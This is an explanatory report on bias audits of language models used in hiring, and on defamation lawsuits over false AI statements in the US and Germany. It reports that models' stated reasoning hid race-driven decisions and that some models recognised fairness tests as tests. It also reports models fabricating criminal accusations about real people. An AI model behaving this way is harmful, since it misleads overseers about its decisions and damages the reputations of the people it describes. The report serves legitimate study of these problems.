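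None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The gender results, which cover 13 of the models, were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

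Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to reduce bias first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear gap. But the study didn't test what caused the change, and a single model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023. The finding about later models is better supported because it covers eight developers.

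The models had very little to judge, because each applicant was a short structured record and the posting gave only the company, job title, location and date, with no duties or requirements. They also answered in one word, so the experiment could miss any effect of a name that was too small to turn a "yes" into a "no". In a separate experiment, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra gave the weaker résumés lower scores out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted them less often for only two.

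A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of pairs (3,643). It favoured the Black name in about 9% of pairs and the White name in about 6%, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some of these differences were probably random.

### Stable facts and unstable praise

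In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied how an applicant's name affects the summaries that a recruiter might read instead of a résumé. They assembled 1,073 invented résumés from the US government's descriptions of occupations and matched them to real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini and three open models wrote 982,656 summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job.

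Changing the applicant's name hardly changed the facts the models stated. A checking program found that the résumés supported the first three sentences well, although its confidence varied more by the third sentence. Average length and tone were almost the same for all eight groups. The fourth sentence was also usually similar across names, but in the three open models, large differences in wording were more common between two names than between two runs with the same name. In GPT-4o-mini, they were only slightly more common, if at all.

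In one example, Llama summarised an application for a chief executive's job. It used the phrase "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. A program that measures agentic language scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1, respectively. Many recruiters would barely notice the difference in wording, so a big gap in the program's scores doesn't necessarily mean a big effect on the reader.

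To find out whether the wording affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma, rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models saw the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. Gemma wrote the summaries used in the results below.

The researchers measured how often a change of name would change the outcome if applicants needed a score of at least 6. If *k* of the eight versions reach 6, there are *k* × (8 − *k*) ways to pair a version that passes with one that fails. Eight versions make 28 possible pairs, so:

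flip rate = k(8 − k) ÷ 28

If one version passes and seven fail, the flip rate is 1 × 7 ÷ 28, or 25%. If four pass and four fail, it is 4 × 4 ÷ 28, or 57%, the maximum. If all eight pass or all fail, it is zero. The table gives averages over 5,000 sets of eight versions.

| Judge | Material judged | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
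| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The share of applicants whose result depends on the name is higher than the flip rate, which is an average over all applicants. An applicant who would pass under some of the eight names and fail under others has an individual flip rate between 25% and 57%, and every other applicant has a rate of zero. An average of 8.8% therefore means that between 15% and 35% of applicants would get different results under different names. For the full summaries, the range is about 8% to 18%.

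Scores based on the evaluative sentence alone were clearly the least stable. But a recruiter would normally see the full summary, and scores based on that were about as stable as scores based on the résumé (slightly more stable with GPT-4o-mini as judge, slightly less with Gemma). The experiment therefore doesn't show that summaries make screening more arbitrary overall. Summaries did make it more arbitrary in the tenth of cases where the agency of the evaluative sentence varied most. In those cases, 15.2% of sets had a gap of 2 points or more when scores were based on the full summary, compared with 7.2% when they were based on the résumé.

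An audit that compares group averages would miss most of this variation. Some groups scored higher than others on average when the judges scored résumés. When the judges scored only the evaluative sentence, those differences were negligible, even though individual scores varied more. Suppose an auditor tests 100 applicants under both a Black and a White name. Of these, 40 pass under both names, 40 fail under both, 10 pass only under the Black name and 10 pass only under the White name. The pass rate is 50% under each set of names, so the audit finds no gap, but the name decided the result for 20 applicants.

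When a new name greatly changed the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model with the original name also changed it greatly in 72% to 88% of cases, compared with about 20% if the two kinds of change were unrelated. Repeat runs could therefore identify many fragile judgments. Still, large changes were more common between names from different racial groups than between names from the same group, and a difference in the names' length had no effect. This suggests that the models were responding partly to the race a name implied.

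### What happens in a more realistic prompt

The prompts in these experiments contained little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a model can treat names equally in a simple test but not when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They put different names on 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

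With a simple prompt, the racial gap was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. With Meta's careers page in the prompt, the gap in Mistral's model grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

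The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the praise for diversity from Meta's page, although that praise had seemed a likely cause. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. An employer could therefore test one prompt, find no bias, and then introduce some by changing a sentence about selectivity.

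A human reviewer who read only the models' explanations would not have found the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges differ in other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. A correction aimed specifically at race reduced the gap, which is better evidence that they were.

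### A correction inside the model

That correction changes the model's internal activity rather than its instructions. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks ran a model on invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the lists for each group. The rescaled difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

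When the model later reads a résumé, the correction moves every token to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For a single direction, the formula is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to a length of 1), v·u is the token's position along u, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups' averages are at positions 1 and 3, then b is 2. A token at 2.7 moves down by 0.7 and a token at 1.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end at 2. The rest of the information in v does not change.

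In the four open models, this correction usually cut the gap in interview rates to under 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models, but by 3.7 in the smallest version of Gemma 3 tested. An employer that rents a commercial model has no access to the model's internal activity, so the developer would have to make the correction. The researchers measured only average gaps between groups, so their results don't show whether the correction prevents changes that hurt some applicants and help others but cancel out in the average.

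### Two audits from November 2026

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave higher average estimates for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. This held whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with training in fairness.

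The résumés differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The men's contained words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's had "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the descriptions were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models acting as the ordinary recruiter. In the senior role, only one model showed a clear effect.

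The masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in every model and both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. This is some evidence that agentic wording affects what happens to the person described, a question the experiments on reference letters left open. Part of the effect may be reasonable, though, since "technical lead" could describe a better-paid job than "people manager".

The November audit by Roy and colleagues used newer open models and Indian job descriptions. It found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between applicants with surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and applicants with other surnames. Some individual scores did differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 out of 100 for an IT job. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from each résumé,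 Nadar, whose surname was in the protected group, scored 55 and Duraisamy scored 78. Nemotron produced a 23-point gap in the other direction for two legal applicants. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show how far scores can diverge but not how often.

A parallel test used first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron showed 29. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's.

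The order of the résumés had a much larger effect than the names did. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to choose between two applicants, all four picked the stronger applicant more often if the stronger applicant's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger applicant less than half the time. An applicant could therefore lose to someone less qualified because of the order in which the software loaded the files.

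### Why the results conflict

One proposed explanation is that models favour minority applicants when they rate people one at a time but penalise some of them when they rank people side by side. An earlier study found this pattern in requests for charitable aid. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for the same pattern in hiring, lending and medical triage with five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

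The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, the ranking test was sensitive enough to rule out a penalty of the size found in the charity study.

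When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equal, and in 89% of cases they later described the task as a check for fairness or bias. They might therefore have ranked the applicants more fairly than they would in ordinary use. But when the researchers disguised the test by mixing applicants of different quality, the models described it as such a check only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear racial gap. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by about twice as much as the largest racial effect, although the difference between those two effects could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found an advantage for later positions, so the direction of this bias evidently depends on the model or the task.

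The studies also conflict partly because they ask models for different decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but still recommended lower pay. Some models suggested paying women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. Models can therefore prefer to interview women, as Karvonen and Marks found, and still estimate higher salaries for men, as Keita and colleagues found. A preference for women is common in hiring decisions and scores. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit of 22 models and 70 professions that found this preference in nearly all the models.

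Bias also depends on the type of system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of résumé search in which embedding models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. These models turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. Developers train them to match texts, not to answer questions, so they may not get the training that made chatbots more even-handed. Some employers use an embedding model to choose which résumés a chatbot then assesses, so even a fair chatbot can't help an applicant whom the search has already left out.

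Model age probably accounts for the change from favouring White names to favouring Black names or neither, but it can't explain everything, since the models from 2023 and 2024 that Keita and colleagues tested all estimated higher pay for men. Context is the least settled explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether current models would still treat applicants evenly if the prompt included a real company's careers page.

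### Whether equal averages are fair

In simple yes-or-no screening, current models probably treat racial groups more evenly than human recruiters do. The gap between racial groups was 0.2 points in Vohra and Ravikiran's test and 0.14 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Gao and colleagues', compared with 2.1 points for large US employers. However, the employers thought the applications were real, while the models saw short, artificial ones. None of these audits tested a complete commercial product like the one at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

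When models favour Black or female applicants, the preference compensates individuals poorly for discrimination elsewhere, although some people might welcome it on those grounds. The interview may go to a Black applicant whom no other employer turned away, at the expense of a White applicant who never benefited from bias. A 12-point preference is also several times the average gap among human recruiters. An advantage at one stage does not cancel a disadvantage at another, since a woman who is more likely to get the job but starts on lower pay could lose money every year she stays.

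Nghiem and colleagues argue that arbitrary treatment is a harm in itself, even when no group does worse on average. They draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who are concerned with systems that exclude people arbitrarily and on a large scale. One objection is that hiring has always involved luck. Recruiters get tired and disagree with one another, and tossing a coin between two equally good applicants seems fair.

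The objection is weaker if many employers use the same model. If an applicant has an even chance with each of ten employers who decide independently, the chance that all ten reject them is about one in a thousand. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in two. With real employers, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because they write different prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found that a small change to a prompt can change the result.

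Averages can also hide discrimination in the human baseline. Large US employers showed no gender gap on average, but a woman who applied to a company that favoured men was still at a disadvantage. An audit of a model should therefore report both the average gap between groups and how often a new name changes an individual's result. It should also report how often the result changes when the name stays the same, since an employer can't otherwise tell whether the model is reacting to the name or is unreliable.

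## Court rulings on defamation by AI

A person whom a language model falsely describes can sue for defamation, the main legal claim for damage to reputation. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide from the US law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what that person must show. The statement must be a false statement of fact about them, and it must have harmed their reputation. The defendant must have been at fault and must have published the statement, which in law means communicating it to anyone other than its subject.

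In most AI defamation cases, nobody disputes that the statement was false. The two sides argue about whether a reader would take a model's answer as fact, whether anyone read it, whether a company can be at fault for a sentence that none of its staff wrote, and what the subject lost. None of the US suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta or Google is known to have ended in a judgment for the plaintiff. Most plaintiffs have been public figures or businesses, so the rulings are an uncertain guide to how a private person, such as a nurse or a tenant, would fare.

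### Whether a model's answer is a statement of fact

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, according to the ABA Journal, but after more questions it described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the answer was wrong, and he never published it.

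Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia over an answer from ChatGPT. Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, sets out the judge's three independent grounds: the answer didn't communicate facts, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't recover damages.

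On the first ground, Cason held that a reasonable user like Riehl "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'" without trying to verify it (quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She relied partly on OpenAI's general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and partly on Riehl's circumstances. ChatGPT's replies had included statements that it couldn't read the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things.

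Those circumstances make the result easy to defend as applied to Riehl, but a landlord who looks up an applicant usually has no document to check the answer against. The general warnings matter more in other cases. Goldman points out that if they are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit is pointless. The think tank AEI sees a benefit in the ruling, which gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults, but a company can print a warning without making its model more accurate. The warning also goes to the reader, while the person harmed is the subject, who never agreed to the terms of use. And because it appears with true and false answers alike, it doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

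The test is also questionable. A reader who decides to verify an accusation has already understood it as a claim of fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that as users come to trust AI more, it will become harder to argue that reasonable users don't take its answers as fact.

In *Keene v. Google*, Google used a similar defence for its AI search summaries. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving life without parole, at one point for murdering three women. He says one summary cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Keene actually got a suspected serial killer to talk in prison, so this looks like the kind of role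 reversal that affected Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau.

Google argued that the summaries weren't statements of fact, because they carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and were only a starting point for research. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case go ahead. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, reports that he treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether a visible disclaimer would have protected Google.

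Keene filed an amended complaint in October, adding statements as recent as September 28. According to one summary, he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". He says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. This statement may be harder to sue over than the claim about a life sentence, because US law generally treats a statement as true if its main point is true, and Keene did go to prison. People with a real criminal record therefore have less protection when a model exaggerates it.

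Confusing two people can also be defamatory, even if each fact is true of one of them. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a summary from Microsoft's Bing combined Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. It introduced the educator and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". That sentence is false about the educator, so a court should have little difficulty finding falsity. But no court has decided the question, because the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024. Technology companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, so a subject who also uses the company's products may have given up the right to go to court.

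### Readers and fault in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. He sued Google two months later. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss that case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

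According to Starbuck, he began complaining in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google written complaints on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received both.

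The lawsuit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI gave between August 14 and October 17. Four repeated the claim about the Capitol. Others contained fabricated reports of sexual assault accusations, a conviction for violating a restraining order, and a guilty plea after he supposedly shot a man in the leg. Google made three arguments, but didn't argue that any of these claims were true.

Google first argued that Starbuck hadn't shown publication, because he didn't say who had received the answers or in what circumstances. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about claims they got from Google's AI, and that his children and colleagues had also received false statements. He added that, according to Google's AI, 2,843,917 users had seen false information about him. Google replied that he was accusing the model of constant falsehoods while asking the court to believe this one figure.

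Adams accepted the figure for now because, at this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The figure is close to worthless as evidence, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations and may well have made the number up. But the case can now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. If Google kept records of the answers, those records could show how many people received them, which news reports about false accusations almost never establish.

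Google also relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams gave two reasons for not following it. First, Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw, whereas Google's disclaimers were not yet in evidence. Second, under Delaware law it is enough that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, without proof that a reader believed it.

Google's second argument concerned fault. In US law a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show this about the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck relied on his complaints to Google and on the AI's "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams added that the AI's alleged invention of sources could also support a finding of actual malice,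 although neither side had explicitly argued this. He called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before discovery. The admission is probably no more reliable than the user count. The two written complaints could be much better evidence, but Adams had not seen them and didn't know which false statements, if any, they identified.

The third argument was that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged any damage. Adams found that his claims of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, were enough under both Delaware law and the law of Tennessee, where he lives.

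The ruling doesn't find that Google defamed anyone. Adams didn't have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can.

A private person such as Joanne Pratt, the teacher in the earlier example, would generally have to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The Walters ruling suggests that this could still be difficult. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but he offered none. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading". Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge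 it. Pratt would probably need to hire her own expert, which few people can afford to do over a lost job.

### Volokh's case for liability after notice

Eugene Volokh is the law professor whose question to ChatGPT produced the accusation against Jonathan Turley. In his 2023 article "Large Libel Models?", he proposed that once someone had shown a company that its model was producing a particular fabrication, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block it, such as filtering answers before users see them. If it did nothing, it would know that the next answer of the same kind was false, so even a public figure could prove actual malice. This would partly meet Cason's concern, because a company could still offer an imperfect model without preventing every falsehood in advance, as long as it dealt with the errors people reported.

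One reply, from Quinn Emanuel, is that courts usually assess fault at the moment of publication, so a later refusal to correct a statement doesn't prove that the publisher knew it was false when it appeared. That reasoning works well for a newspaper article, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and each answer can be a new publication. All 22 answers in Starbuck's lawsuit came after both of his 2025 letters.

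A company's knowledge is harder to establish when the next falsehood differs from the last. If the letters mentioned the Capitol claim, Google had notice of it before the model repeated it four times. But the letters could hardly have warned Google that the model would invent a shooting in October. A court could treat repeated warnings about one person as a reason for the company to check everything the model writes about that person, though this would extend Volokh's proposal well beyond blocking a known fabrication.

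Blocking also has drawbacks. A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it, and a filter on an exact phrase misses the same accusation in other words. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring him to do so at that stage. Companies might also remove true information to avoid a lawsuit. For example, a convicted fraudster could complain about accurate answers, and the company might find it cheaper to block them than to investigate. A US appeals court cited a similar risk in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) when it refused to make online services liable for users' posts after being notified about them.

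That risk is smaller for fabrications than for disputed facts or complaints about tone, because a company can often check whether a cited article exists. So Volokh's proposal seems strongest for the clear cases, though it protects only subjects who find out what the model wrote. Pratt can't notify anyone, because she doesn't know about the summary that lost her the job.

### What the subject lost

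Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has some of the clearest evidence of financial loss. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had pulled out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. The company says none of the pages Google linked to reported such a lawsuit. Four of its officers, who were named in some of Google's summaries, are also suing, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes.

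As in Ashley MacIsaac's case, the people who made the decision gave the AI summary as their reason, which is unusually direct evidence that the summary caused the loss. The amount is harder to prove. Quinn Emanuel reports that the company claims between $110 million and $210 million but alleges documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, less than 1% of even the lower figure. Much of the rest presumably depends on customers who never called, and they can't be asked why they didn't.

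Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had acted too late, as Mealey's reported in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The case was still in pre-trial in February, and no ruling on the defamation claim itself is known.

Walters admitted that ChatGPT's answer had caused him no actual damage, and he couldn't get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

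US law sometimes lets a court presume damage without proof of a specific loss. If the statement concerns a matter of public interest, the plaintiff must first prove actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without actual malice because the report was a private matter. A false statement in a confidential report on a job applicant could be treated similarly, although state rules vary and no AI case has tested this.

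In England and Wales, a claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks a claim like Walters' would be hard to win there because the only reader didn't believe the answer. She adds that it can be hard to prove how many people saw a false answer, since a model may write something different for each user. But an answer with only one reader could still cause serious harm if that reader is an employer who believes that an applicant lost her licence.

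### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content "provided by another information content provider", so a person defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue whoever wrote it, not Facebook. Quinn Emanuel describes the law's application to AI output as unsettled. Cason's three grounds didn't include Section 230, and Google didn't cite it in arguing for the dismissal of Starbuck's case.

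The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. That wording is a serious obstacle for AI companies because no third party wrote that Walters had embezzled money or that Starbuck had shot a man, so the subject has no other author to sue. The definition depends on who created the information, not who first used the words. A company could argue that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request, but a human libeller also learned every word from other people.

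It is harder to decide whether Section 230 protects AI search summaries, because they are partly based on specific web pages. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search preview showed a man's name just after the words "indecency with a child". Those words came from the entry for a different case on the same page, and Google's software had shortened the text between them and his name. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. Although the preview seemed to mix up the two cases, all of its words came from the page.

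A summary that fairly paraphrases one defamatory article would therefore have a reasonable claim to protection, while a pure fabrication has a very weak one. The Battle summary falls in between. Other sources may have supplied the facts about each man, but if Bing's model combined them, the defamatory meaning came from Microsoft's software.

### Germany: a summary as Google's own statement

A Munich court considered a similar question under German and EU law and ruled against Google on May 28, 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and included advice on how to resist demands for payment. The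 model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies.

The publishers complained to Google on February 2 by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. Later versions of the summary warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which suggests that the system could by then distinguish the two.

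German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after it has learned of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this rule. It found that the AI Overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Because Google offered the AI and controlled its algorithms, the court treated the summary as Google's own statement. It also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries, so there was less reason to protect the summaries.

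Google argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the possibility of checking a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the article corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is a better answer than the one in Walters, at least for search summaries, because people read them to avoid opening the pages.

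The court also considered a rule close to Volokh's proposal, under which a duty to check would arise only after notice. It left this question open because the publishers had given notice and Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. The court rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations, because that could leave the publishers with no remedy against anyone. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims.

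One difference from the US cases is that the publishers asked for an injunction rather than compensation, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is interim and comes from a court of first instance, and Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

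Both claimants were publishing companies, so the court based its decision on a company's right to its business reputation. The reasoning should apply at least as well to a private person, because German courts derived that right from the one that protects individuals. A person could also have made a data-protection claim, which was not open to the companies.

Other German courts have reached related conclusions. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes a September 2025 Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno sees the rulings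 as converging. They agree that a company can be responsible for what its AI writes, but they rest on different laws, and the Federal Court of Justice has yet to decide.

### Referees and others who pass the text on

Anyone who repeats an AI's false statement can be liable for it, along with the AI company. An employer who signs and sends an AI-drafted reference has made its statements their own. In Lambert's example, a reporter asks a chatbot about a college footballer and reports an arrest that was actually of another player with the same name. The footballer could sue the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company.

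The person described may find it easier to prove fault against whoever passed the text on. Quinn Emanuel notes that there will often be a record of the user's prompts, the model's answer and what the user did next. If Pratt's former head teacher typed four lines of notes, and the letter accuses Pratt of something that isn't in them, the chat history would show that the head had no basis for the accusation. But Pratt would first have to see the letter, and referees often write in confidence.

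References are also protected in England and most of the United States by a "qualified privilege", which covers honest statements to someone with a legitimate reason to receive them, such as a prospective employer. Without it, few managers would risk writing anything critical. A referee can lose the privilege by acting with malice, which broadly means knowing that the statement is false or not caring whether it is true. In some US states, lesser fault is enough to lose it.

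This rule is awkward to apply to AI drafts. In England, a head teacher who reads the draft carelessly but honestly believes it would probably keep the privilege, because carelessness alone isn't malice. One who signs without reading it has no belief about its contents, and a court could reasonably treat that as not caring whether they are true. The subject may also be able to sue for negligence, because the House of Lords held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) that an employer who gives a reference owes the employee a duty of reasonable care. Signing an unchecked AI draft that contains a false accusation looks like a clear breach of that duty. The invented reading scheme in Pratt's letter would be a poor basis for a defamation claim, since it makes her look better.

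Defamation law is least useful against evaluative wording. "Not a team player" is hard to sue over because no evidence could prove it false, whereas an employer's records could disprove "Three colleagues asked not to work with her." An opinion can still be grounds for a suit if it implies false facts. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that adding "I think" to an accusation doesn't turn it into a protected opinion.

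The Munich court went somewhat further. It treated the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, but still prohibited it because it was based on a false link to other companies. The court also gave the opinion less weight than a person's because it came mainly from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. By that reasoning, a woman could challenge a model's mention of "possible concerns about past conduct" if the concerns came from another woman's lost licence.

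Neither approach would help an applicant whose model-drafted reference describes her as "pleasant" but would have described her as "brilliant" if she had a different name. The description is favourable, implies no false fact and may well be the referee's honest view.

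## Lawsuits and rules on background checks, tenant reports and applicant scores

Defamation law offers little to an applicant whose reference calls her "pleasant", but the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers praise as well as criticism. It gives companies that sell reports on people duties towards those people, and most of these duties apply even if everything in the report is true. All of the duties depend on the text being a consumer report.

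### What makes a text a consumer report

The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over applicant scores, quotes the Act's definition of a consumer report. The report must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, usually for a fee. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness or "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". It must be used, or expected to be used, to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance, a job or something else the Act covers, such as a tenancy. A spoken report can qualify, and so can one composed by a program.

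Most of what went wrong for Joanne Pratt, the teacher in the earlier example, falls outside this definition. The Act exempts a person's account of their own dealings with the subject, so the head teacher's letter isn't a consumer report. The web search summary probably isn't one either, because the school district ran the search itself and Google doesn't sell its summaries as reports for employers.

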